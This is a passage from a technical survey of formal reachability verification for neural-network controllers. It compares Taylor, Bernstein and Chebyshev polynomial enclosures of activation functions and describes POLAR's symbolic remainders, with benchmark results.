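| 2 | 0.25 | ±0.125 | ±0.0625 |
| 4 | 0.1875 | ±0.094 | ±0.034 |
| 8 | 0.137 | ±0.068 | ±0.017 |

Degrees 3 and 5 are omitted because, on this range, they produce exactly the same polynomials as degrees 2 and 4. This happens because the kink falls on a grid point when the degree is even.

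The coin flips also explain the slow decline. At z = 0, the random grid point K has mean 0 and variance |a|b/k. For a large k it is close to normally distributed, and the positive part of such a variable has an average of its standard deviation divided by √(2π). This gives

p(0) ≈ √(|a|b / (2πk)),

or about 0.4/√k on [−1, 1]. Halving the gap takes four times the degree, and a centred remainder of ±0.01 would take a degree of about 400. High degrees are impractical in any case, since the tool truncates all terms above the order of its Taylor models.

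Narrowing the range is more useful than raising the degree, because halving the gap takes either half the range or four times the degree. The gap also depends on where the kink is. On [−0.1, 1.9], which is as wide as [−1, 1], the degree-2 gap is 0.09 instead of 0.25. The gap is large on wide ranges. *BERN-NN* (2022), which uses Bernstein polynomials to bound network outputs, plots the approximations of ReLU on [−6, 10] at degrees 1, 2, 8 and 16. Their gaps at the kink are 3.75, 2.34, 1.06 and 0.76.

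The last column of the table gives a reason to question whether a tool should use Bernstein polynomials. The Remez algorithm can find the polynomial of a given degree with the smallest possible error, and proving that error is easy for ReLU. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) describes how to do so by finding the largest and smallest values of the polynomial to the left of 0, and of the polynomial minus z to the right. The best quadratic on [−1, 1] is 1/16 + z/2 + z²/2. To the left of 0, its extreme values are 1/16, at −1 and 0, and −1/16, at −1/2. The right side is symmetric, so the error is at most 1/16.

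But this polynomial is steeper than ReLU. Its slope runs from −0.5 to 1.5, while the Bernstein polynomial's slope stays between 0 and 1. A steep polynomial amplifies any remainder from earlier layers. If the polynomial part of the neuron's input ranges over [−1, 1] and the incoming remainder exceeds about ±0.15, the Bernstein version gives the smaller remainder, even though its own error is twice as large.

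### What the ReLU rule gained

Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with its predecessor, POLAR, on plant 5 from the ReachNN tests, whose ReLU controller has three hidden layers of 100 neurons. With the same settings, POLAR-Express computed tighter flowpipes and took 1.8 seconds instead of 7.1. POLAR-Express can also process neurons in parallel, but it ran on a single thread here, so parallelism does not explain the speedup. One benchmark is weak evidence of how much tighter the enclosures become in general.

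The rule also makes ReLU controllers quicker to analyse than smooth ones. On plant 5, passing the Taylor models through the network took 1.8 seconds in total for ReLU, compared with 3.7 for sigmoid and 3.8 for tanh networks of the same size. On TORA, it took 0.05 seconds for ReLU and 0.7 for each of the others. This is partly because ReLU neurons require no samples, and many are enclosed exactly because their input range does not contain 0. For networks without ReLU, the single-threaded POLAR-Express is identical to POLAR.

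### Why the smaller error can lose

For sigmoid and tanh, the tool can use either a Taylor polynomial or a Bernstein polynomial. Wang and colleagues show that choosing the one with the smaller proven error can be a mistake.

They state the issue as the accuracy preservation problem. Suppose two Taylor models enclose the same function on the same domain, and one has a narrower remainder than the other. Does it still have the narrower remainder after the tool substitutes another Taylor model for its variable? With Taylor model arithmetic, the answer is no. Their counterexample uses two enclosures of the sigmoid:

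- Taylor: 0.5 + 0.25x − 0.02083x³ + [−0.000079, 0.000192];
- Bernstein: 0.5 + 0.24855x − 0.004583x³ + [−0.000242, 0.000242].

The neuron's input is x = 0.1y − 0.1y² + [−0.1, 0.1], with y in [−1, 1]. Wang and colleagues report that substituting this input into the Taylor form gives a remainder of [−0.0466, 0.0477]. Substituting it into the Bernstein form gives a narrower remainder of [−0.0253, 0.0253], although the Bernstein form's remainder was the wider of the two before substitution.

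The result depends on the incoming remainder of ±0.1, which is hundreds of times larger than either polynomial's error. After substitution, the new remainder is mainly this old remainder multiplied by the polynomial's coefficients. The Taylor polynomial has larger coefficients because it matches the sigmoid's slope and curvature at x = 0, where the sigmoid is steepest, whereas the Bernstein polynomial reflects the average slope over the whole range. A larger cubic coefficient also widens the enclosure, because interval arithmetic does not account for the cubic term partly cancelling the linear one.

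The published figure of ±0.047 for the Taylor form seems to be wrong, however. The linear term turns ±0.1 into ±0.025, the cubic term adds about 0.0004, and the polynomial's own error adds at most 0.0002, for a total of about ±0.0256. The same calculation for the Bernstein form gives ±0.0252, in line with the published value. The counterexample therefore still holds, but the Taylor form's enclosure is only 1 to 2% wider than the Bernstein form's, rather than almost twice as wide.

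The effect is larger when the range is wider. Take a sigmoid neuron whose input consists of a polynomial with range [−0.8, 0.8] and a remainder of ±0.2, so that the full range is [−1, 1]. At order 3, the two polynomials are

- Taylor: 0.5 + 0.25z − 0.0208z³, with a proven error of 0.0053;
- Bernstein: 0.5 + 0.2352z − 0.0042z³, with a proven error of 0.0060 from 1,000 samples.

| Contribution to the new remainder | Taylor | Bernstein |
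|---|---|---|
| Old remainder through the linear term | ±0.0500 | ±0.0470 |
| Old remainder through the cubic term | ±0.0102 | ±0.0020 |
| Error of the polynomial | ±0.0053 | ±0.0060 |
| Total | ±0.0655 | ±0.0550 |

The Bernstein form is 16% narrower here. If the input had no remainder, only the third row would count and the Taylor form would be better.

POLAR therefore computes both forms for each sigmoid or tanh neuron, substitutes the neuron's input into each, and keeps the one with the smaller remainder after substitution. This requires a line of samples and an additional composition per neuron. The choice minimizes the remainder only at that neuron. The two forms pass on different polynomials as well as different remainders, and the next layer may amplify the chosen form's remainder more than it would have amplified the other's. Comparing all combinations is infeasible, since 192 neurons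 with two options each give 2¹⁹² combinations.

### How often the tool picks Bernstein

In the quadrotor runs that *POLAR* reports, the Bernstein form was chosen for only between 0 and about 10% of the neurons. Most neurons have narrow input ranges as long as the initial set and the remainders stay small, and on narrow ranges the Taylor form is usually more accurate. For a sigmoid neuron with input range [0.9, 1.1], the order-3 Taylor polynomial has an error of about 0.0000005, while the degree-3 Bernstein polynomial has an error of about 0.00015, almost 300 times as large. Halving the range divides the Taylor error by about 16 but the Bernstein error only by about 4.

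The picture changes completely for a neuron with input range [−10, 10]. There the order-3 Taylor bound is ±53, and, as Xie and Alanwar showed, raising the order eventually makes it worse. A Bernstein polynomial is an average of the sigmoid's own values, so it stays between 0 and 1 like the sigmoid itself, and its error cannot exceed 1 on any range. On [−10, 10], the degree-3 polynomial is

0.5 + 0.0724z − 0.00022z³,

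and its error is about 0.25. That is half the error of the constant 0.5, and the output remains linked to the initial state.

A single remainder of ±53 can start the explosive growth that probably stopped Verisig 2.0 on the quadrotor. POLAR's switch to Bernstein for a few neurons can therefore determine whether the analysis finishes, even when the Taylor form is better for the other 90% of neurons.

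## Keeping remainders symbolic between layers

Choosing the better polynomial for each neuron limits the error that the neuron adds. Remainders from earlier layers can still grow, even with a tight enclosure for every activation function, because each weight matrix turns a box of possible errors into a slanted set and interval arithmetic puts a larger box around it. POLAR avoids most of this growth with symbolic remainders. It stores an error box with the matrices that apply to it, and multiplies those matrices together before computing a range.

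### How boxes add volume

Consider a layer with two inputs and two neurons. The inputs have errors e₁ and e₂, each anywhere in [−0.1, 0.1]. The weight matrix W₁ has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the two activation functions have slopes of 0.8 and 0.5. Ignoring curvature for now, the errors in the layer's outputs are

f₁ = 0.8(e₁ + e₂), f₂ = 0.5(e₁ − e₂).

The tightest box around f₁ and f₂ is ±0.16 for f₁ and ±0.10 for f₂. Its corner (0.16, 0.10) cannot occur, because f₁ = 0.16 requires e₁ = e₂ = 0.1, which makes f₂ zero. The set of possible (f₁, f₂) pairs is a diamond with half the area of the box.

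Suppose the next layer has the same weights and a slope of 0.5 in both neurons. The error of its first neuron is 0.5(f₁ + f₂), which the box bounds by ±0.13. Substituting the formulas for f₁ and f₂ first gives 0.65e₁ + 0.15e₂, which lies within ±0.08. The box bound is looser because of the wrapping effect, which occurs here across layers instead of time steps.

If a box has half-widths r, the tightest box around its image under a matrix A has half-widths |A|r, where |A| is A with every entry replaced by its absolute value. Boxing after each of two layers gives half-widths |A₂||A₁|r, while boxing once at the end gives |A₂A₁|r. The second are never larger, and they are smaller when positive and negative terms cancel in the product A₂A₁. If all entries are positive, the two are equal.

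Cancellation can be substantial in wide layers. With 64 neurons per layer, slopes of 1, and weights of ±0.2 with random signs, boxing after each layer multiplies a remainder by 12.8 each time, or about 164 over two layers and 2,100 over three. Multiplying the weight matrices first reduces these two totals to about 16 and 26. Trained weights are not random, so the gain in a real controller may be quite different.

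### Where the technique comes from

Flow\* used a version of this idea for linear differential equations before POLAR applied it to networks. Consider a plant x' = Ax + v, where v is an uncertain input. If Φ is the matrix that moves the state forward by one time step, and V contains all the changes that v can cause during a step, the reachable sets follow the rule

Fᵢ = ΦFᵢ₋₁ ⊕ V,

where ⊕ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other. Boxing each Fᵢ would cause the wrapping effect. Chen, Sankaranarayanan and Ábrahám (2015), in *Flow\* 1.2*, instead expand the rule into

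Fᵢ = Φⁱ⁻¹F₁ ⊕ V ⊕ ΦV ⊕ Φ²V ⊕ … ⊕ Φⁱ⁻²V.

They represent the error part of V by its support function, which gives the set's extent in any direction, and compute an interval only at the end. For a plant that rotates by 45 degrees per time step, Φ⁸ is the identity matrix, so an error box returns to its original size after eight steps, whereas enclosing it in a new box at every step would make it 16 times as wide.

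No single matrix describes a whole step of a nonlinear plant, so this method can only cover the linear part of each step. *POLAR* credits the nonlinear version to *Decomposed Reachability Analysis for Nonlinear Systems* by Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2016). They combined it with a way of splitting large systems into smaller ones and tested their program on benchmarks with 7 to 30 dimensions. A network layer has the same structure as a nonlinear time step, except that each layer has its own matrix.

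### Splitting each layer

Suppose a layer receives the Taylor models p + I, where I is a box with one interval per input. Let W be its weight matrix and b its biases. *POLAR* splits the polynomials for the activation functions into a linear part, with the coefficients in a diagonal matrix Q, and a part N that contains the constants and all terms of degree 2 or higher. If I_σ is the box of the polynomials' errors, the layer's output lies in

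QWp + Qb + N(W(p + I) + b) + I_σ + QWI.

The last term is a matrix times a box, and POLAR leaves it unevaluated. It reduces everything else to an ordinary Taylor model q + J. With Φ as a short name for QW, the output of the first layer is

q₁ + J₁ + Φ₁I₁.

The second layer's linear part multiplies all three terms by Φ₂. The polynomial Φ₂q₁ becomes part of q₂, and the two error terms remain unevaluated:

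q₂ + J₂ + Φ₂J₁ + Φ₂Φ₁I₁.

After layer i, the output is

qᵢ + Jᵢ + ΦᵢJᵢ₋₁ + ΦᵢΦᵢ₋₁Jᵢ₋₂ + … + Φᵢ⋯Φ₂J₁ + Φᵢ⋯Φ₁I₁.

The matrix in front of each error box is the product of the matrices of all the layers that the error has passed through. POLAR keeps one list of boxes and one list of matrix products. At layer i, it does the following:

1. It computes a box around the sum of all stored errors. With this box it finds each neuron's input range and chooses the polynomials.
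2. It computes qᵢ + Jᵢ, using the same box wherever the incoming error appears in N.
3. It multiplies every matrix in the list of matrix products by Φᵢ and adds Φᵢ itself as a new entry.
4. It adds Jᵢ to the list of boxes.

After the output layer, POLAR multiplies each box by its matrix, adds up the results and returns a single polynomial with a single error box.

The split is most effective when the polynomials are centred on the midpoints of the neurons' ranges. For example, a sigmoid neuron with range [2.8, 3.2] has a slope of 0.045 at the midpoint. Expanding its order-2 Taylor polynomial in powers of z instead of z − 3 gives a linear coefficient of 0.168, most of which the quadratic term cancels near z = 3. If the linear term stays symbolic while the quadratic term becomes an interval, this cancellation is lost, and the quadratic term adds up to 0.13 times the incoming remainder, compared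 with 0.008 times in the centred form.

### The example with both methods

In the two-layer example, Φ₁ has rows (0.8, 0.8) and (0.5, −0.5), and Φ₂ has rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Their product Φ₂Φ₁ has rows (0.65, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.65). Suppose every neuron adds a new error of up to 0.01, so that J₁ and J₂ are both ±0.01 in each dimension.

With symbolic remainders, the original error contributes (0.65 + 0.15) × 0.1 = 0.08 to each output of the second layer. J₁ contributes (0.5 + 0.5) × 0.01 = 0.01, and J₂ another 0.01, for a total of ±0.10. Boxing after the first layer gives remainders of ±0.17 and ±0.11, so each output of the second layer has a remainder of ±(0.5 × (0.17 + 0.11) + 0.01) = ±0.15. The last row of the table adds an output layer with the weights of W₁ and no activation function.

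| After | Boxed at every layer | Symbolic remainders |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | ±0.17 and ±0.11 | ±0.17 and ±0.11 |
| Layer 2 | ±0.15 and ±0.15 | ±0.10 and ±0.10 |
| Output layer | ±0.30 and ±0.30 | ±0.19 and ±0.13 |

The methods agree after one layer because neither has boxed anything twice. In an actual network, symbolic remainders would also make J₂ slightly smaller because the error entering the nonlinear terms would be narrower.

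### What still becomes a box

A matrix cannot represent the square of an error, or an error multiplied by a polynomial in the initial state. At every layer, POLAR therefore replaces the incoming error with a box in all nonlinear terms. It includes the result in J, which does not preserve the result's dependence on the errors that caused it.

How much this matters depends on the width of the neuron's range. In the earlier example of a sigmoid neuron with range [−1, 1] and an incoming remainder of ±0.2, the Taylor form passed on ±0.0655. Of this, ±0.0500 came through the linear term and can stay symbolic, while the other ±0.0155 becomes a new box. On a narrower range, the symbolic share is larger. If a ReLU neuron's range lies entirely above 0, the whole remainder stays symbolic.

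POLAR still chooses each neuron's polynomial without considering the later layers. Shen and Chou point out that passing linear Taylor models forward through a network approximates each neuron independently, so the errors accumulate.

Precision is also lost at the network's output, where POLAR's algorithm turns the sum of all errors into an ordinary box. This removes the link between the state's remainder and the control input's remainder. In the first example, the controller u = −0.5x, known to within ±0.05, left a remainder of ±0.125 after two steps because state and input had separate error boxes. If the remainders are kept symbolic, the state after one step is 0.5x₀ + e and the next input is −0.25x₀ − 0.5e + d, where e and d are at most 0.05 in size. Their sum, 0.25x₀ + 0.5e + d, has a remainder of only ±0.075. Continuing symbolically would keep the remainder below ±0.1 at every step,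 whereas separate boxes make it grow by a factor of at least 1.5 per step. Symbolic remainders within the network reduce the error that each control step adds, but they do not stop this growth between steps.

### The cost of the extra matrices

Symbolic remainders make the running time of POLAR's network algorithm grow quadratically with the number of layers instead of linearly, because each new layer multiplies all the stored matrices. A network with M hidden layers and an output layer requires M(M + 1)/2 matrix products, which is 6 for three hidden layers and 15 for five. The tool must also store one matrix and one box per layer, and the widest layer limits their size.

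For small controllers, this takes a modest amount of computation. In the six-input attitude controller, the matrix products take about 340,000 multiplications, compared with up to 3.4 million for passing order-3 polynomials through the network. *POLAR* also reports tests on quadrotor controllers with two to five hidden layers of 64 to 200 neurons, and the running time scaled well with both the number of layers and their width. The tool proved that the quadrotor reaches its target with every controller tested.

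### How much it helps on the quadrotor

*POLAR* reports an ablation study in which individual techniques are switched on and off to measure their effects. The test case is the 12-state quadrotor and sigmoid controller on which Verisig 2.0 failed. Positions and velocities start anywhere within a given radius of 0, while angles and rotation rates start at 0. The controller has to bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06. The analysis covers 50 control steps of 0.1 seconds.

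Huang and colleagues ran four configurations: plain Taylor models, Taylor models with symbolic remainders, Taylor models with the option of Bernstein polynomials, and Taylor models with both additions. They used initial radii from 0.05 to 0.4 and Taylor models of order 2 to 4. The table gives the width of the altitude's remainder after the last step, in thousandths.

| Radius | Order | Plain | With symbolic remainders | With Bernstein option | With both |
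|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.065 | 0.50 | 0.065 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.062 | 0.47 | 0.062 |
| 0.1 | 2 | failed | 2.3 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.22 | 1.7 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.19 | 1.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 9.0 | 1.9 | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5.0 | 0.92 | 4.7 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 4 | failed | failed | failed | 37 |

All four configurations failed at radius 0.2 with order 2, and at radius 0.4 with orders 2 and 3.

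Symbolic remainders made the final remainder about 5 to 8 times narrower in every case where the plain method finished. At radius 0.1 and order 3, the width fell from 0.0018 to 0.00022. Raising the order narrowed the remainder much less. At radius 0.05, order 2 with symbolic remainders gave a width of 0.00013, while order 4 without them gave 0.00049.

*POLAR* describes both techniques as significant improvements on their own, but the Bernstein option alone narrowed the remainder by only 4 to 13% in the cases that the plain method could finish. It helped more in harder cases. At radius 0.1 and order 2, it allowed the analysis to finish without symbolic remainders, and combining the two techniques halved the width obtained with symbolic remainders alone.

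At radius 0.4, only the combination of Bernstein polynomials and symbolic remainders at order 4 finished. A large initial set probably gives some neurons such wide input ranges that their Taylor error bounds become very large, and symbolic remainders cannot reduce an error that a neuron has just added. Bernstein polynomials limit that error, but without symbolic remainders, existing errors still grow from layer to layer. Even with both techniques, the remainder was 0.037 wide, almost a third of the target's width of 0.12.

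In the easier cases, symbolic remainders probably made no difference to the verdict, since the widest remainder that the plain method produced in any completed run was 0.009, which is small compared with the target. But at radius 0.2 and order 4, they cut the running time from 761 to 403 seconds, even though the tool had to multiply more matrices. *POLAR* attributes this to tighter enclosures, which leave fewer states to analyse in the later steps. At radius 0.05 and order 2, where remainders were small anyway, they increased the running time slightly, from 229 to 233 seconds.

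The study covers one plant with a sigmoid controller, so the factor of 5 to 8 may not carry over to other systems. Remainders are also only part of the difficulty, since with both techniques at order 4, the running time still grew from 270 seconds at radius 0.05 to 1,271 seconds at radius 0.4.

### Processing neurons in parallel

Like Verisig 2.0, POLAR-Express can process the neurons of a layer in parallel, computing their weighted sums and applying their activation functions on several processor threads. It still has to process the layers in order.

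Wang and colleagues measured the effect using 12 threads on a six-core computer. The table shows the time spent on the network, in seconds, excluding the time for the plant's differential equation.

| Benchmark | Hidden layers | One thread | 12 threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, sigmoid | 3 × 64 | 809 | 317 |
| Spacecraft docking, tanh | 2 × 64 | 25.5 | 15.8 |
| Attitude control, sigmoid | 3 × 64 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
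| Plant 5, ReLU | 3 × 100 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Plant 1, ReLU | 2 × 20 | 0.09 | 0.54 |

Parallel processing saves time when each neuron requires a lot of computation. The quadrotor and attitude controllers have hidden layers of the same size, but the quadrotor has twice as many state variables, which allows far more terms in each polynomial. For the small ReLU controllers, managing the threads took more time than parallel processing saved. Solving the plant's differential equation also limits the overall gain. For the quadrotor, this step took about 200 seconds with or without parallel processing, so the total running time fell by a little less than half, from 1,007 to 529 seconds.

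## Taylor, Bernstein and Chebyshev polynomials on wide sets

For a sigmoid neuron with a wide input range, a Taylor polynomial can add a large error that symbolic remainders cannot reduce. A polynomial fitted at well-chosen points across the whole range avoids this problem. Xie and Alanwar proved how wide an input range each kind of polynomial can handle, then measured how much the difference matters in a closed loop of controller and plant.

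### Where the Taylor series stops converging

The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is smooth at every real number, but poles in the complex plane, points where the function goes to infinity, limit where its Taylor series converges. Two of these poles are at z = ±iπ, where the exponential equals −1 and the denominator is zero. A Taylor series converges only inside the largest disc around its centre that contains no pole. For expansions at 0, the radius of this disc is π ≈ 3.14 for the sigmoid and π/2 ≈ 1.57 for tanh, whose nearest poles are ±iπ/2.

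The ends of the range [−4, 4] lie outside the sigmoid's disc of convergence. At z = 4, the Taylor terms of degree 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 have sizes 1.00, 1.33, 2.13, 3.45 and 5.60. Their signs alternate, so the partial sums swing more widely as terms are added. The largest error is 0.82 at order 4, 2.1 at order 8 and 3.5 at order 10. The constant 0.5 has a largest error of 0.48, which is smaller than that of any higher-order Taylor polynomial.

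The position of the range matters as well as its width. The sigmoid's Taylor series at m has a radius of convergence of √(m² + π²), the distance from m to the nearest poles. The range [2, 10] is as wide as [−4, 4], but its midpoint is about 6.8 from the nearest poles and only 4 from its ends, so the series converges on the whole range. The radius is smallest at m = 0, where the sigmoid is steepest and where a controller that uses it to switch between two modes makes the switch. Sharper switches reduce the radius further, because the nearest poles of sigmoid(z/τ) are at ±iπτ and move closer to the real line as τ decreases.

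### Chebyshev points and the Bernstein ellipse

An interpolating polynomial of degree N agrees with the function at N + 1 chosen points. If the points are evenly spaced, the error near the ends of the range can grow exponentially with the degree, even for smooth functions. (Bernstein polynomials also use values at evenly spaced points, but they avoid this problem by averaging the values instead of passing through them.) Chebyshev points avoid the growth by being denser near the ends. Trefethen's textbook *Approximation Theory and Approximation Practice* (2013) describes them as the projections of evenly spaced points on a semicircle. For degree 3 on [−1, 1], the variant that Xie and Alanwar use has points at ±0.38 and ±0.92.

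The resulting polynomial is close to the best one of its degree. Trefethen (2011), in *Six Myths of Polynomial Interpolation and Quadrature*, cites a theorem that, for degree N, its largest error is at most 2 + (2/π) log(N + 1) times the smallest possible, or 3.4 times for degree 8. It is also much easier to compute than the best polynomial, which requires the iterative Remez algorithm.

The poles still affect how fast the error shrinks, but through an ellipse instead of a disc. A Bernstein ellipse has its two foci at the ends of the range. (It is named after the same mathematician as Bernstein polynomials but has nothing to do with them.) For a range of half-width w, its size ρ is the sum of its two half-axes divided by w. If the function has no poles or other singularities inside the ellipse, and its absolute value there is at most M, then the interpolating polynomial q of degree N satisfies

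|g(z) − q(z)| ≤ 4M / ((ρ − 1)·ρᴺ) for every z in the range.

A disc that covers the range [−w, w] must reach a height of w above the real line. An ellipse around the same range can be as flat as necessary, so it can always pass below the poles. If the nearest poles lie at a height d above and below the midpoint, every ρ smaller than

ρ* = d/w + √(1 + d²/w²)

works. For the sigmoid on [−4, 4], ρ* is 2.06, so the error roughly halves with each additional degree.

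A larger ellipse gives faster decay but also a larger M, which goes to infinity as the ellipse approaches a pole. The smallest bound therefore comes from an ellipse smaller than the largest permitted one. *Quantum Channel Polynomial Processing* (2026), which uses the same theorem for an unrelated purpose, notes this trade-off.

### How wide a range each polynomial can certify

Xie and Alanwar fix a tolerance ε and ask for the largest half-width w at which the proven remainder is at most ε. They assume that the function's nearest singularities are a pair of simple poles, mirror images of each other across the real line, at distance d from the midpoint. Their dichotomy theorem has two parts:

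- **Taylor:** w is at most d·ε^(1/N), times a factor that approaches 1 as the degree N grows. High-degree Taylor polynomials therefore cannot certify a half-width of d or more.
- **Chebyshev:** every half-width is possible once N is at least log(4M/((ρ − 1)ε)) / log ρ, for some ρ below ρ*. For wide ranges, this degree grows roughly in proportion to w/d.

The proof of the Taylor part separates the two nearest poles from the rest of the function. A pole at ζ contributes a term A/(z − ζ), whose Taylor series is a geometric series in (z − m)/(ζ − m), so its remainder after degree N is known exactly and is proportional in size to (w/d)ᴺ⁺¹ at the edge of the range. The remainders from the two poles can cancel at individual points, but their phases change along the range, so they cannot cancel throughout a short stretch near the edge. Allowing for this cancellation weakens the lower bound on the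 error by at most a factor of N. The rest of the function has its poles further away and contributes less. The true error is at least (c/N)·(w/d)ᴺ⁺¹ for some constant c, and so is any sound remainder. Solving for w gives the limit. The Chebyshev part follows from the ellipse bound, since a suitable ellipse exists for every w.

For a sigmoid centred at 0 and a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the measured Taylor limit stayed below π, with a half-width of about 0.22 at degree 4, 1.42 at degree 16 and 2.37 at degree 48. The Chebyshev limit passed π at around degree 20 and reached 5.1 at degree 32 and 5.7 at degree 48. But the ellipse bound with ρ = 1.44 certifies a half-width of 7.7 at degree 48, so the program's fixed list of ellipses was probably too coarse.

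### Remainders that a tool can prove

The ellipse bound is only one of the remainders that Xie and Alanwar use. Another comes from the general formula for interpolation errors. If q agrees with g at the points z₀, …, z_N, then for every z in the range there is a ξ in the range with

g(z) − q(z) = g⁽ᴺ⁺¹⁾(ξ)/(N + 1)! · (z − z₀)(z − z₁)⋯(z − z_N).

A Taylor polynomial is the special case in which all the points coincide at the midpoint. The formula becomes the Lagrange remainder, and the product can be as large as wᴺ⁺¹. With Chebyshev points, the product never exceeds wᴺ⁺¹/2ᴺ, the smallest maximum possible for any choice of points, so the same bound on the derivative gives a remainder 2ᴺ times smaller. Brisebarre and Joldeş (2010), in *Chebyshev Interpolation Polynomial-based Tools for Rigorous Computing*, had already proposed using this factor for proven enclosures.

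The controller u = 2 − 4·sigmoid(2x) from the section on Taylor models had a remainder of ±0.0213 at order 3. Using Chebyshev points reduces the remainder to ±0.0027.

The derivative bound also stops converging when the set is too wide. For a sigmoid centred at 0 it behaves like (w/2π)ᴺ⁺¹, so the factor of 2ᴺ only raises the limit on w from π to 2π. The ellipse bound has no such limit but is often looser at low degrees. On [−4, 4] at degree 8, the derivative bound is 0.022 and the ellipse bound is about 0.08. At degree 16, they are 0.0006 and 0.0004. A third bound adds the maximum of |g| to the absolute values of all the polynomial's coefficients. It is crude but always finite. The program computes all three and keeps the smallest, which is sound because each bound is sound.

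Even the smallest bound is well above the true error, which is 0.0018 at degree 8. Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that at low degrees their Chebyshev bounds can be up to ten times looser than their Taylor bounds, relative to the true errors.

Brisebarre and Joldeş explain that earlier attempts to build a complete arithmetic on Chebyshev polynomials had difficulty with products and compositions. Xie and Alanwar avoid most of this difficulty by using Chebyshev points only to approximate functions of one variable, then substituting the current set into the resulting polynomial. They store sets as polynomial zonotopes, but this step is the same as in the layer-by-layer algorithm. *POLAR* could therefore offer a Chebyshev polynomial as a third option. Computing its coefficients takes about as much work as computing Taylor coefficients.

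### The three polynomials on [−4, 4]

Xie and Alanwar compared the largest errors of all three polynomials for the sigmoid on [−4, 4].

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 64 | 1.6 million | 0.010 | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

At degree 64, the Chebyshev error is close to the limit of double-precision arithmetic. The Bernstein error is safe but shrinks slowly. *Perturbed Bernstein-type operators* (Acu and Gonska, 2018) gives its rate as 1/N for functions with a continuous second derivative and 1/√N for functions that are only Lipschitz. The sigmoid is in the first group, so doubling the degree roughly halves its error, while ReLU is in the second. Xie and Alanwar are too optimistic both in stating the rate as 1/N for all Lipschitz functions and in describing the Bernstein error as losing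 a digit with every doubling.

*Polynomial approximations to continuous functions and stochastic compositions* (2016) presents a theorem that Voronovskaya proved in 1932. On a range [−w, w], the error of a Bernstein polynomial of degree N at z is approximately (w² − z²)·σ″(z)/(2N) for large N. The error therefore cannot shrink faster than 1/N wherever the function is curved, even if the function is very smooth. For the sigmoid on [−4, 4], the largest error is about 0.70/N, so a Bernstein polynomial would need a degree of about 390 to match the accuracy of the Chebyshev polynomial of degree 8.

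### Incoming remainders can reverse the ranking

These errors are for a neuron whose input is known exactly. In the earlier comparison of Taylor and Bernstein forms, the sigmoid neuron's input was a polynomial with range [−0.8, 0.8] plus a remainder of ±0.2. The degree-3 Chebyshev polynomial for the full range [−1, 1] is 0.5 + 0.2498z − 0.0189z³, with a proven error of 0.0007.

| Contribution to the new remainder | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
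|---|---|---|---|
| Old remainder through the linear term | ±0.0500 | ±0.0470 | ±0.0500 |
| Old remainder through the cubic term | ±0.0102 | ±0.0020 | ±0.0092 |
| Error of the polynomial | ±0.0053 | ±0.0060 | ±0.0007 |
| Total | ±0.0655 | ±0.0550 | ±0.0599 |

The Chebyshev polynomial is about eight times as accurate as the Taylor or Bernstein polynomial, but the Bernstein form produces the narrowest remainder. A tool that offers Chebyshev polynomials would therefore benefit from *POLAR*'s method of substituting the input into each form before choosing one. Xie and Alanwar did not test Bernstein polynomials in closed loops, so it is unclear whether they would do better there than Chebyshev polynomials.

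### Results in closed loops

For the closed-loop tests, Xie and Alanwar ran the same program twice, changing only the polynomial used for each one-variable function. They enlarged the initial set until the analysis failed. They also checked the enclosures against 200,000 sampled trajectories and found no violations. The table shows how many times wider the initial set could be with Chebyshev polynomials than with Taylor polynomials, both of degree 4.

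| System | Nonlinear function | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| TORA with sigmoid or tanh controller | sigmoid, tanh | 1.25–1.67 |
| Cruise control with tanh controller | tanh | 1.05 |
| Oscillator whose damping a sigmoid switches | sigmoid | 1.09–1.16 |
| Oscillator with rational damping | 1/(1 + x²) | 1.11–1.22 |
| Pendulum | sine | 1.07–1.16 |
| Orbiting body | x^(−3/2) | 1.02 |
| Van der Pol and Duffing oscillators | polynomials only | 1.000 |

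The two versions returned identical numbers in 280 pairs of runs on the polynomial systems, which need no approximation. The sine has no poles, so its Taylor series converges everywhere and Chebyshev polynomials improve on it only by a constant factor.

A small gain can still change the verification result. Two oscillators, one with rational damping and one with a sigmoid switch, had to keep both states within ±3.2 for 100 steps and end within ±0.5. The Taylor version's enclosure grew out of control at step 17 for the rational damping and step 21 for the sigmoid switch, and it returned "unknown" for both. The Chebyshev version proved both specifications. However, Xie and Alanwar chose large initial sets that lay between the two versions' limits, so the tests show that such cases exist, not that they are common.

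On TORA with a sigmoid controller, the Taylor version failed once the initial set was 76 times as wide as in the published benchmark, and raising its degree from 4 to 8 did not help. The Chebyshev version worked until the set was 102 times as wide. At 82 times the benchmark width, the two enclosures differed by at most 10% during the first five control steps. The Taylor enclosure was 1.7 times as wide as the Chebyshev enclosure at step 7 and 3.6 times as wide at step 9, and it failed at step 10. The Chebyshev enclosure did not fail in any of the ten steps, but by the end it was 8 times as wide as the true set.

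With the published initial sets for TORA, cruise control and ReachNN's plant 1, both versions proved the specifications, and their enclosures agreed to eight significant digits because the neurons' input ranges were so narrow that both polynomials were almost exact. Even with larger initial sets, the two versions tied on TORA's published safety limits of ±2, because the true trajectories come close to those limits. The Chebyshev version did better only when the limits were ±4 or wider.

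All these proofs concern a discretized model. Xie and Alanwar replace the plant's differential equation with one step of a fourth-order Runge–Kutta formula, a standard numerical approximation, and enclose the formula's results. A proof about the actual plant would also have to enclose the formula's error and all the states between steps. These additions would be the same for either polynomial, so the comparison is fair, but a "proven" verdict here is weaker than one from Flow\* or *POLAR*.

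### Why the gain stays small

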